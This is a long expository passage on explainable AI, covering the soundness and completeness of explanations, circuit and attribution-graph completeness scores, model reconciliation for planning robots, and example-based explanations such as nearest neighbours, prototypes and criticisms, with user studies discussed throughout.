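*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) borrows two terms from logic to describe explanations. *Soundness* is how truthfully each part of an explanation describes the system, and *completeness* is how much of the system the explanation describes. Replacing a complicated formula with a simple rule makes an explanation less sound, while showing only a third of the real formula makes it less complete.

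They varied both in a study of a music recommender. The recommender had the listening records of about 200,000 people. It found the 15 whose tastes best matched a list of artists that the participant had named, and picked 20 more artists from their records. Then 100 decision trees, which are flowcharts of questions about a song's tempo, loudness and so on, voted on which songs she would like. Each participant got one of four sets of explanations on paper:

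| Soundness | Completeness | Why this song? | What else participants saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A sample of the real trees | All 15 listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of the process |
| Medium | Medium | One tree that imitated the 100 | 10 listeners, the program's confidence |
| High | Low | A sample of the real trees | 5 listeners |
| Low | High | A single question that imitated the 100 trees | All 15 listeners, the program's confidence, an overview of the process |

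The 17 participants heard up to eight songs and said after each one why they thought the program had recommended it. The researchers scored their understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones. Most people who saw the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to work best. Three of the four highest scores came from people who saw the most sound and most complete version. Some of the worst scores came from people who saw the sound but incomplete version. People who saw the unsound but complete version came second on average and thought the explanations were well worth the effort of reading, but they trusted them least, and one complained that the program kept citing loudness.

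Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but with only four or five people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive. Two of their other observations are more useful here. Participants could not tell unsoundness from incompleteness, and those given the unsound but complete version rated it as slightly more sound than complete. People may therefore not notice when an explanation is incomplete. Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. This suggests that people may not believe an explanation is complete even when it is.

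Later studies by Ahn and colleagues, Winikoff, and Lai and colleagues have not settled the matter, because their results differ and none of them varied soundness and completeness separately. *New theory on explanatory completeness* describes five experiments by Joanna Korman and a colleague on what makes people judge one explanation more complete than another. In their theory, an explanation seems complete when its causes and effects fit together into a single mental model. If so, a short explanation whose parts fit together could seem complete regardless of how much it omitted.

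### One sufficient reason can hide another

A perfectly sound explanation can still mislead through what it omits. Suppose a model f gives the output f(x) for an input x. A set S of the input's features is a *sufficient subset* if fixing those features fixes the output, whatever the other features are:

f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on all the features in S

The subset is *minimal* if removing any feature from it would break this guarantee.

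Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has either a guarantor or both a good income and a clean credit history. An applicant has all three. Her income and history together are enough for approval, but neither is enough alone, so {income, history} is a minimal sufficient subset. The only other one is {guarantor}, which is also enough alone.

Either subset is a correct explanation, but a program that displays only one hides the other. If it displays {income, history}, she may worry that she would no longer qualify if she lost her job, even though her guarantor would be enough. If it displays {guarantor}, she may think that she could not have got the loan by herself. The omission also matters to an auditor. Suppose the bank never intended to lend to people without an income. An auditor who saw only {income, history} for this approval would have no reason to suspect that the model ignores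 income whenever there is a guarantor.

She would learn more by also asking what would have reversed the decision. The applicant would have had to lose her guarantor and either her income or her clean history. Reversing the approval requires blocking both routes to it, so the answer always includes at least one feature from each sufficient subset.

The program could list every minimal sufficient subset, but there may be far too many. If a bank approved anyone who met at least 10 of 20 criteria, an applicant who met all 20 would have 184,756 such subsets.

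The same problem occurs inside neural networks. Researchers often look for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that reproduces its behaviour on some task. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that if two paths through the network each suffice, a search for the smallest accurate circuit will keep one and discard the other. Most searches disable parts of a working network to see which ones matter. This finds parts that are needed together, since losing any one breaks the behaviour, but it can miss parts that can substitute for each other. Restoring parts of a disabled network finds these substitutes but can miss parts that are needed together, so Chen and colleagues combine the two methods. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found that alternative paths were typically backups for the same function.

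Our loan rule shows why testing features one at a time is risky. If the applicant loses any one of her three advantages, the bank still approves the loan, so none of them seems to matter. If an applicant with none of them gains just one, the bank approves the loan only if that one is the guarantor. Neither test shows that income and history count.

### When the explanations conflict

The bank could at least display both subsets, since they describe the same rule. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that explanations of a network can also contradict each other. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the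 network. Each of these circuits had, on average, 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' behaviour. This gave more than 45,000 explanations in total.

Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they described different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different neurons. The standard tests could not show which explanation was right, since every one passed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of different widths, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

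Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are very different from large language models, and that the problem might not carry over. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that recognized handwritten digits. They discuss the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer who only wants a particular intervention to work. It is more of a problem for an auditor who wants to know why a model acts as it does, because an explanation that passes every test may still give the wrong reasons.

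### Printing the residual

Some attribution methods make it easy to state how much an explanation omits. They are *additive*, meaning that the scores of all the features sum to the model's output:

f(x) = b + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here b is a baseline, such as the output when every feature is absent, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. If a program displays only some of the scores, it can add up the rest and print the total as the *residual*, the part of the output that the displayed scores leave unexplained. With the relevance filter and the six-word film review, for example, the program could have printed "words shown: +0.05; words not shown: +0.40".

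The *Shapley value*, a well-known additive method from game theory, adds the features in every possible order, records how much each one changes the output when added, and averages the results. Suppose approval of the loan counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the applicant starts with nothing. She could acquire the three advantages in six orders. The guarantor turns refusal into approval unless she already has both income and history, so it does this in four orders. Income does so in one order and history in one. The scores are therefore about 0.67 for the guarantor and 0.17 each for income and history, which add up to 1 before rounding.

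A program that displayed only the guarantor could add "0.33 not shown". This is better than displaying {guarantor} alone, because the applicant learns that something else counted in her favour. But a residual gives only the size of what is missing and doesn't show what the missing reasons could have done alone. She might conclude that the hidden reasons were worth only a third of an approval, when they would have been enough without the guarantor.

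A residual can also be misleading when hidden scores cancel out. Suppose a credit model gives an applicant's postcode a score of +0.6 and her age −0.6, and the program displays neither. Together they add nothing to the residual, although the model used both. Printing the sum of the hidden scores' absolute values, 1.2 here, would solve this.

LIME needs another correction, because its formula g only approximates the model f, so its weights need not add up to the real output. If D is the set of displayed features, the gap has two parts:

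f(x) − (w₀ + sum of weights in D) = (sum of weights not in D) + (f(x) − g(x))

The hidden weights make the explanation less complete, while the approximation error makes it less sound. It would be better to report the two separately, because the recipient could get a more complete explanation by asking for more words, but this would not reduce the approximation error.

### Correcting what the recipient believes

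Another approach is to ask what a recipient must know for a decision to make sense. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) applies this to robots and other planning agents. A plan may look wrong to a person because she has a mistaken picture of the robot or its surroundings. In *model reconciliation*, the robot explains its plan by correcting parts of that picture.

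Their example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so Fetch's plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. A person who knows none of this would think tucking was a wasted step.

Let H be the person's picture and E a set of true corrections to it. The corrections explain a plan π if, once she accepts them, she can think of nothing cheaper:

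C(π, H + E) = C\*(H + E)

C is the cost of the plan and C\* is the cost of the best plan, both according to the corrected picture. Sreedharan and colleagues call such an explanation "complete", although it may leave out most of what the robot's program contains. The smallest one is the *minimally complete explanation*. For Fetch, it is the single fact that the robot must tuck its arm before moving.

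If the person later learns that the torso must be lowered too, the plan will look wrong to her again, because she still doesn't know that tucking lowers it and so thinks that Fetch needs an extra step. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the smallest set of corrections E for which the equation holds and continues to hold when any further true corrections are added.

| Fact about Fetch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic | Everything |
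|---|---|---|---|
| The arm must be tucked before moving | Yes | No | Yes |
| The torso must be lowered before moving | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tucking the arm also lowers the torso | No | Yes | Yes |

The more durable explanation is longer but does not contain the shorter one, so a designer can't always start with the shorter one and add to it later. To find the minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries out corrections until the plan looks best. To find the minimally monotonic one, it starts from the robot's own model and looks for the most facts it can withhold without the plan ever ceasing to look best. Either search can have several equally short answers, as with the sufficient subsets.

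This shows precisely how much a designer may leave out, but it requires knowing what the recipient believes, and she must be able to work out the best plan. Because the goal is to make the plan look right, the smallest explanation is empty if a person's mistakes already make the robot's plan look best, and her mistakes remain. If the robot's model is wrong, the "corrections" will spread its errors, though someone who knows better could at least spot them.

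### The search-and-rescue study

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach in a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot is inside a damaged building, and a commander outside has an old map. Rubble has blocked some paths and new ones have opened.

In the first study, 22 participants played the robot. They saw both maps and marked corrections on the commander's map to show that a plan would work and was the best available. Twelve of them could give as much information as they liked, and they mostly corrected every difference between the maps. But the researchers told the other 10 to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete.

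In the second study, 27 participants played the commander. They saw a plan on each of 12 maps and judged whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for an incorrect one, and gave up 5 for an explanation. The explanations were minimally complete, covered every difference between the maps, or covered only the differences that affected actions in the plan. The last kind shows that a plan will work but doesn't always show that it is the best one.

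Participants who asked for an explanation chose correctly in the large majority of cases. This was generally true even when the explanation could not prove that the plan was the best, so they seem to have noticed what it left unproven. This result is more encouraging than that of Kulesza and colleagues, perhaps because a map lets people check a route for themselves.

The researchers warned participants in the study of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan, but every plan was possible and every correction was true. We therefore can't tell whether the explanations would have helped anyone notice that a robot's map was wrong. The researchers also left out minimally monotonic explanations, which they thought would matter more in long collaborations, so the study does not show how people react when a later fact overturns an explanation.

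### Attribution graphs

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have measured what their explanations leave out in a much more complicated case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, which are diagrams of how a language model arrived at a particular output.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes it. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the MLPs using millions of *internal features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can recognize, such as the word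 "digital" or basketball. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a *replacement model*.

The best replacement model for a small 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong:

MLP output = transcoder's imitation + error

They also freeze attention, so that information moves between tokens exactly as it did in the original model. The corrected version matches the original perfectly, but this is not evidence that the explanation is good, because a terrible transcoder would match just as well once its larger errors were corrected. The match also doesn't extend to other prompts, since the errors are specific to the input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes about its own use of the method.

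The researchers then draw the graph, whose nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active internal features, the errors, and the possible outputs. Arrows show how much each node contributed to later ones. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, so the graph is a series of additive attributions, one for each node. The error nodes are the residual. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so nobody can trace them back further.

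### The completeness and replacement scores

To measure how much depends on the errors, the researchers take the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and scale the contributions so that those entering each node add up to 1. They then calculate two scores:

- The *completeness score* is the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features rather than errors. Nodes with more influence on the output get more weight.
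- The *replacement score* is the share of the influence on the output that runs all the way from the tokens through features, without coming from an error at any point.

Suppose a token activates feature A, which activates feature B, which produces the output. At each of these three steps, 80% of the input comes from the previous step and 20% from an error. The completeness score is 0.80, because every node is 80% explained. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, because only about half of the influence on the output traces back to the token. The completeness score counts partial explanations, while the replacement score falls as the chain gets longer.

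Cross-layer transcoders do well on the replacement score partly because they shorten these chains. On one prompt, a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a set of transcoders that each covered a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. But a shorter chain can be less faithful. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. They acknowledge that if the original model really builds up the idea over several layers, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it.

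Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it by removing the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. They count the removed nodes as errors when they recalculate the scores, so the cost of brevity becomes visible. For one prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
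| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by 0.17. With these figures, a reader can decide whether the simpler graph is worth the lower score.

However, most readers will look at the paper's simplified diagrams, which contain only a few hand-picked groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not score these diagrams. They explain that the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as features that recognize a prompt as a maths problem. An auditor might be looking for one of these parts, which are constant influences like the oxygen in the Challenger explosion.

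### What the scores do not count

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits, some of which do not affect the scores. For example, they asked a model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered B. The graph attributes this answer to a feature active on the token after "(B", but it does not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. That step depended on attention, which the researchers had frozen. The scores compare features with errors, and frozen attention is neither, so a graph could score well while omitting how the model found the right answer.

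The graphs normally show only active features, so they can also miss reasons that depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes the subject of a question. Whether the model makes something up can depend on this suppression.

The scores do reveal some failures. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. This is worrying for anyone checking a model's safety, because unusual inputs are where they would most want an explanation.

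Even a graph with no errors could be unsound, because it describes the replacement model, which might reach the same result in a different way from the original. To check this, the researchers changed internal features and compared the effects in the two models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but diverged considerably over more layers. They therefore treat the graphs as a source of hypotheses to test on the original model.

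Scores from different graphs may not be comparable either. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The features might have explained more of the longer conversations, or the rise might be a side effect of the tokens having a smaller share of the influence. The paper leaves the question open. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes graphs that show only how a model differs from the one its developers started with, so they leave out everything the two models have in common. The graphs have no error nodes to represent this omission, because they explain text generated by the paper's adapter rather than by the target model.

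### What a score of 0.53 means

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to automate graph simplification, which can take an expert about two hours per prompt. Their program tests how each feature responds to several related prompts and groups features that seem to have the same function. They applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, with the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

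In the June 2026 version of their paper, the program sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "capital". With everything else counted as error, this selection scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. A selection made by hand for the same prompt contained 21 features and scored 0.70 and 0.30. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for making attribution graphs, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8. Those scores are for other, smaller models, so they do not show that its graphs are better.

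A replacement score of 0.53 means that, on this prompt and with attention frozen, slightly more than half of the influence on the output runs from the prompt entirely through the displayed features. The score is not the probability that the explanation is right, or the share of the model's reasons that it names. The remaining influence could be many trivial effects or one important one. It could even include a separate route to the same answer, like the applicant's income and history when the bank mentions only her guarantor.

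Birardi and Paulo also tested whether their groups contained the right features. They suppressed the features for another state, boosted those for Texas, and checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 40 of the 49 other states when they boosted the Texas features their program had selected, and for 38 when they boosted the ones people had selected. (The program selected the suppressed features in both cases, since nobody had selected any by hand for the other states.) The hand-picked features did almost as well despite a much lower replacement score.

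They also tried boosting and suppressing the most influential features, regardless of what those features seemed to represent. This worked for at most 6 of the 49 states, even though the boosted features had more total influence than those in the program's groups. So a selection can account for much of the influence in a graph without containing the features that control the answer. The program's own groups were less reliable on other tasks. Similar swaps succeeded for 78% of pairs when the task was to name the author of a book with a given character, but for only 19% when it was to give a painter's first name.

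## Explaining a prediction by examples

The explanations described so far state reasons, as scores, rules or diagrams. A program can instead show the recipient other cases, with the model's output for each, and let her infer the reasons. A model may have learned from a million cases, but a screen has room for perhaps four, so designers still need a rule for choosing which to show.

### Nearest neighbours

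The simplest rule is to show the *nearest neighbours*, which are the past cases most like the one in question. The program needs the new case x, the model f, a collection of past cases, and a distance d that measures how much two cases differ. It can return either of these:

- the *same-label neighbour*, which is the past case z with the smallest d(x, z) among those where f(z) = f(x)
- the *other-label neighbour*, which is the past case z with the smallest d(x, z) among those where f(z) ≠ f(x)

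A prediction can be explained with a similar case that the model gave the same label, which works like a legal precedent, or with one that it gave a different label, which serves as a foil. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) generated both kinds of example for a model that reads chest X-rays, and calculated that the examples carried more information about the diagnosis than feature attributions did.

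Both depend on the distance, which may have little to do with how the model works. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone who earns over £30,000 and ignores everything else. It approves an applicant who is 40 and earns £31,000. The bank has three earlier cases, and the program uses ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

| Earlier applicant | Age | Income | Decision | Distance with income in thousands | Distance with income in pounds |
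|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi | 40 | £45,000 | Approved | 14.0 | 14,000 |
| Joan | 60 | £32,000 | Approved | 20.0 | 1,000 |
| Mark | 41 | £29,000 | Refused | 2.2 | 2,000 |

If the program measures income in thousands, the same-label neighbour is Ravi, and the applicant may suspect that the model tends to approve 40-year-olds. If it measures income in pounds, the neighbour is Joan, whose case suggests that a 20-year age gap didn't affect the decision. The model is the same in both cases. Mark is the other-label neighbour in both columns, but he differs from the applicant in both age and income, so she can't tell which difference led to his refusal.

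Designers can avoid the problem with units by measuring distance inside the model. Karolczak (2025) describes how to do this for a random forest, a model made of many decision trees that vote. If two cases end up in the same place in one tree out of three, the distance between them is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. Cases are then close when the model sorts them the same way. But they may not look alike to the recipient, who then has trouble seeing how the example relates to her.

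### When no past case is close enough

Property valuers often have no close match for a house, so they adjust the price of a roughly similar one. Suppose the similar house sold for $500,000. It has 1,000 square feet less living space than the house they are valuing, but its build quality is two grades higher. If 1,000 square feet are worth $70,000 and each grade is worth $30,000, the adjusted price is $500,000 + $70,000 − $60,000 = $510,000.

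In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted this to explain an AI's predictions. Fixed rates are inaccurate when the predictions don't rise in a straight line, so they built a program that moves from the known house to the new one in steps, changing one attribute at a time where it can. It shows roughly what the model would predict for each house along the way.

In a test of the step-by-step version, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries by giving a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Everyone saw one to four examples per question. One group saw only the examples, and the other three also saw either a straight-line formula fitted to the examples, adjustments at fixed rates, or the step-by-step version. People with the step-by-step version made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other three groups, which did about equally well. Adding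 a second example reduced errors, but adding a fourth increased them.

Each series of steps ends near the model's prediction for the new house, so some of the benefit may have come from having a good estimate to copy. One of the five property professionals Zhang and colleagues interviewed also objected that the houses in between do not exist and so have no market price.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface that shows the nearest neighbours of an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and lets users edit the recording themselves. A doctor who thinks an odd feature of the recording misled the model can alter that feature and see whether the output changes.

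### Prototypes and criticisms

Neighbours explain one output at a time. Someone who wants to know what a whole category looks like needs *prototypes*, which are examples chosen because they are typical. The 2023 survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* notes that some long-established clustering methods already provide prototypes, because they use real data points as the centres of their groups. However, someone who sees only prototypes can miss the unusual cases in a category.

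Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, therefore added *criticisms*, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. Their method, MMD-critic, takes a set of data, the number of prototypes and criticisms wanted, and a *kernel*, which is a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between x and y. Identical points score 1, points 1 apart score 0.61, points 2 apart score 0.14, and points 6 apart score practically 0.

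The program looks for prototypes whose distribution matches that of the data. It measures the mismatch using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). For data points x and prototypes z,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) − 2 × average k(x, z) + average k(z, z′)

where each average covers all pairs, including a point paired with itself. The first term is the same whichever prototypes the program picks. The second makes the mismatch smaller if the prototypes are close to many data points, and the third makes it larger if they are close to each other.

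If one prototype is chosen for the data 1, 2, 2, 3, 9, it is 2, because that choice gives the lowest MMD². The average similarity between data points is 0.485, and the average similarity of 2 to the data is (0.61 + 1 + 1 + 0.61 + 0)/5, or about 0.643. Choosing 2 therefore gives MMD² = 0.485 − 2 × 0.643 + 1, or about 0.20. Choosing 1 or 3 gives 0.55, and choosing 9 gives 1.08.

If the designer wants more prototypes, checking every combination would take too long, so the program works greedily, adding one point at a time and always picking the one that leaves MMD² lowest. Under certain conditions on the kernel, this achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reduction that the best possible set would achieve (Jitkrittum, 2017, *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, slides about the paper).

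To find criticisms, the program uses the *witness function*, which shows where the data and the prototypes differ:

witness(x) = average similarity of x to the data − average similarity of x to the prototypes

A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent that region, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. The name comes from the definition of MMD as the largest gap, over a whole family of functions, between a function's average on the data and its average on the prototypes. The witness function, suitably scaled, is the one that produces the largest gap. With 2 as the prototype, the other values in our data have these scores:

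| Point | Similarity to the data | Similarity to the prototype | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.61 | −0.14 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The program picks the point whose score is furthest from zero, so 9 is the criticism. We have to leave out the second 2, because its score is 0.64 − 1, or −0.36, and the program would otherwise pick it as a criticism even though it is identical to the first 2. When a designer asks for several criticisms, the program also adds a bonus for variety, so that it doesn't return points that are all unusual in the same way.

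Whether a point is labelled a prototype or a criticism depends on how many prototypes the designer asks for. If she asks for two, the greedy search picks 9 as the second, because adding it lowers MMD² to 0.14, while adding 1 or 3 gives 0.18. The explanation then presents 9 as a typical case. The most poorly represented points are now 1 and 3, with scores of +0.17, because half of the prototypes are at 9 but only a fifth of the data is. A recipient who doesn't know how many prototypes the designer asked for could easily read too much into either label.

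### Do criticisms help?

In a pilot study by Kim and colleagues, participants saw six groups of similar animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and had to say which group a new picture belonged to. Participants were right 87.5% of the time when shown prototypes and criticisms from each group, and 75% of the time with prototypes alone. They scored 55% with the same number of randomly chosen pictures and 56% with the full set. But the study had only four participants, a weakness Jitkrittum also raises, and scores varied so much that the gap between 87.5% and 75% is only weak evidence that adding criticisms helped. Participants also answered faster with prototypes alone.

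*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) later found that adding criticisms didn't help. MMD-critic scored 50.6 with them and 53.2 without. A method that altered pictures in small steps designed to make the model change its label did better than both. It used pictures that kept their label after ten steps as prototypes and pictures that lost it after one as criticisms.

This second method uses the model, whereas MMD-critic only describes a set of data. MMD-critic will choose the same examples for two models that label pictures differently if its kernel compares the raw pictures. An auditor would have to run each model on the examples to learn anything about it. Neither method can show a kind of case that is missing from the data. In the arthropod program's photographs, for instance, even the strangest spider would be on a web, so nobody would see what the model does with one on a wall.

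### Choosing examples as a teacher would

A good teacher picks examples with a particular pupil in mind. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, turned this into a rule. The program needs the new case d\*, the label y\* that the model gave it, a pool of possible examples, and a simulated learner. It chooses a set of examples τ with a probability proportional to how likely the learner would be to arrive at the model's label after seeing them:

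P(τ | y\*, d\*) ∝ P_learner(y\* | d\*, τ)

Suppose there are three possible sets, and the learner would reach the model's label with probability 0.9 after seeing the first, 0.6 after the second and 0.3 after the third. These add up to 1.8, so the program picks the first set half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time.

The rule works only if the simulated learner resembles the real one. Yang and colleagues simulated the learner with a slightly modified copy of the image classifier they wanted to explain. They confirmed that the classifier and people tended to find the same categories difficult.

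In their experiment, 631 participants in 15 groups looked at photographs and predicted which of two labels the classifier had chosen. In one case, it had labelled a picture of a barn "flagpole". Some groups saw four examples, two for each label. Others saw heatmaps showing which parts of the pictures had mattered to the classifier, and the rest saw both or neither. The researchers deliberately used twice as many wrong classifications as right ones.

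They expected people to assume that the classifier thinks as they do, which they call *belief projection*. A person who always knew the right answer and always attributed it to the classifier would predict all of its correct labels and none of its mistakes. People who saw no explanation came fairly close to this:

| Share of labels predicted correctly | No explanation | Well-chosen examples and heatmaps |
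|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The explanations made people more willing to believe that the classifier had made a mistake. This raised their overall score partly because mistakes were common in the experiment. If people behaved the same way with a classifier that was right more than about 64% of the time, the explanations would lower their score, because the losses on correct labels would outweigh the gains on wrong ones.

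When Yang and colleagues analysed the groups separately, the improvement in predicting the classifier's mistakes came from the heatmaps, which also made people slightly worse at predicting its correct labels. Showing examples made no significant difference on average. Well-chosen examples were better than random ones when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong. They were most useful for categories that people didn't know well, such as similar breeds of terrier, presumably because they showed people what the categories looked like.

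Under this rule, the program chooses examples to lead the learner to the model's label, whether or not that label is correct. For the picture of the barn, it looks for examples that make "flagpole" seem the natural answer. Such examples are appropriate if the recipient has to predict the model's label, but if she has to identify the picture or decide whether the model is right, they steer her toward the wrong answer.

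### Typical examples and lookalikes

People often want an explanation most when a model has just failed. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied explanations of such failures with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a program tries to guess what people are drawing. *Normative* explanations showed users typical drawings of what they had tried to draw. *Comparative* explanations showed drawings from other categories that were similar to the user's.

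When the program failed to recognize a drawing, people who saw normative explanations felt they understood the program better and rated it as more capable. Comparative explanations did not always improve people's opinions of the program. The researchers suggest that comparative explanations sometimes exposed its limitations and surprised people.

The higher ratings may have been fair, since someone who sees 20 good drawings of a kangaroo may realize that hers was bad. But she could also conclude that when the program is at fault, because typical drawings show only what the category looks like. A drawing from another category at least shows what the program might have confused hers with, and if the two look nothing alike to her, she has found a flaw in the program.

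Examples can also make mistakes look more reasonable. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) reports two experiments in which 349 people in total judged a classifier's outputs with and without similar past cases as explanations. People who saw the past cases rated the classifier's mistakes as more correct. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, reports that explanations based on examples or rules often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even wrong ones.

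### Examples compared with feature scores

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) seems to point the other way. Half of the 26 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and guessed which of five professions the person had. Everyone first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with an AI's predictions. For eight of the questions they also saw LIME scores, and for the other eight they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, each with its true label and the AI's prediction for it. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on 10 of the 16.

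With examples, participants were right 71.1% of the time on incomes and 71.2% on biographies, better than either they or the AI did alone. With LIME scores they were right 60.6% and 64.4% of the time, about the same as the AI. Copying the true labels of the neighbours would have given about 60% on either task, so participants must have done more than copy them.

Chen and colleagues also published a breakdown of the decisions. Adding up both tasks gives the number of correct answers before and after participants saw the AI's predictions:

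| | LIME scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (130 decisions each) | 95 alone, 114 with AI | 88 alone, 114 with AI |
| AI wrong (78 decisions each) | 31 alone, 16 with AI | 38 alone, 34 with AI |

When the AI was right, people gave the same number of correct answers either way. Examples had an advantage only when the AI was wrong, and part of that advantage was luck, since participants had already answered more of those questions correctly on their own.

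The examples misled people in this study too, except when they showed that the AI had been wrong about both neighbours. This happened in 23 of the 78 cases where the AI was wrong. Participants got 15 of these 23 right alone and 20 right with the AI. In the other 55 cases, the AI had been right about at least one neighbour, and the number of correct answers fell from 23 alone to 14 with the AI. The AI had never been wrong about both neighbours when its prediction was right, so two wrong neighbours were a reliable warning sign in this study.

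This could explain why studies of examples disagree. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found no benefit from examples and used only examples the model had classified correctly. Participants therefore had no chance to see the model fail.

A model that fits its training data perfectly will be right about every neighbour taken from that data, however unreliable it is on new cases. Showing those neighbours would therefore never warn people that the model gets similar cases wrong. To preserve this warning, a designer should take the neighbours from labelled cases that the model did not learn from. She could also state the warning in words, for instance "the model was wrong about the two most similar cases". It would be worth testing whether people then still need to see the examples.

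### The intuitions people used

Participants thought aloud while they worked with the AI, which let Chen and colleagues trace how they decided to overrule it. They identified three kinds of intuition:

- *About the answer.* One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot, and ignored the AI's prediction for that reason.
- *About features.* Participants noticed that the explanation gave too much weight to something, or that a neighbour differed from the person in an important way.
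- *About the AI's limitations.* Participants distrusted a prediction when the AI had been wrong about the neighbours, or when its explanation relied on gender.

LIME scores interfered with the first kind. The highlighted words drew people's attention before they had formed an opinion, and one participant complained that the highlights made them "think less". With examples, people could read the case first and look at the neighbours afterwards. Some also learned from the neighbours. One participant had guessed that a biography described a psychologist, then saw the same organization mentioned in a neighbour. From this they worked out that the organization had to do with teaching, and correctly switched to "teacher".

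Feature scores also gave people more to disagree with. Some participants rejected correct predictions because they thought a weight was slightly too high or too low, even though they had given the right answer on their own. Most people can say whether two people seem alike, but few have a view on exactly how much age should count towards income.

Participants did not reliably know which explanation had helped them. Eleven preferred LIME scores and ten preferred examples, but seven of the eleven had done better with examples. Those who liked the scores often found them quicker to take in. Comparing cases takes more effort, which may be part of why examples worked.

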